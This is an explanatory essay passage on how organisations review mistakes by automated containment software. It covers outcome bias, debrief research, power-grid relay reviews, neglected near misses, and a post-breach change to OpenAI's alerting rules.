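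The gain from changing a rule depends on how often the mistake would otherwise recur. If unlogged night repairs cause four false isolations a year at $20,000 each, fixing the log saves $80,000 a year. It saves far more if one of those isolations would have interrupted the correction of a dosing fault. A mistake that could happen only once isn't worth a long investigation unless somebody was hurt.

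Reviews can also produce a convincing but false account. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same decision worse when they knew it had turned out badly. Managers who know the engineer was innocent may likewise find the isolation reckless, although it was reasonable on the evidence at 02:40. Managers who want to keep the software may look for reasons to justify the isolation. To guard against both biases, the plant could give an outside reviewer the record without the outcome, mixed with records of real attacks, and ask which machines she would have isolated. A post-hoc explanation may not reflect how the software made its decision, whether it is computed at once or the next day, so it can't replace the replay.

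Some evidence suggests that reviewing past performance helps people. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of debriefs and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. Most participants were people repeating similar tasks, often in training, so the result doesn't show that reviews correct software.

Power grids are a closer comparison. NERC requires owners to examine whether a protective relay operated wrongly, look for the cause and plan a correction. The share of relay operations that were wrong fell from more than 9 per cent in 2015 to about 7 per cent in 2020. Owners also replaced old equipment during those years, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reviews. No published study appears to compare organisations that review their automatic containment mistakes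 with those that don't.

Many organisations may also review the wrong cases. Atif Ahmad and colleagues studied incident response at a large international financial company in 2012. They found that its reviews concentrated on high-impact incidents and neglected near misses and smaller incidents from which the company could have learned more. A 12-minute isolation that did no damage is easy to ignore, but reviewing it may reveal a missing log entry that would later interrupt an urgent repair.

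A review helps only if it leads to a change. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these appeared weeks before the attack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem and unresolved issues automatically pause the work. This change addresses the delay that the review found. To know whether it works, OpenAI would have to record how long later alerts take to reach someone and how often the work actually pauses.
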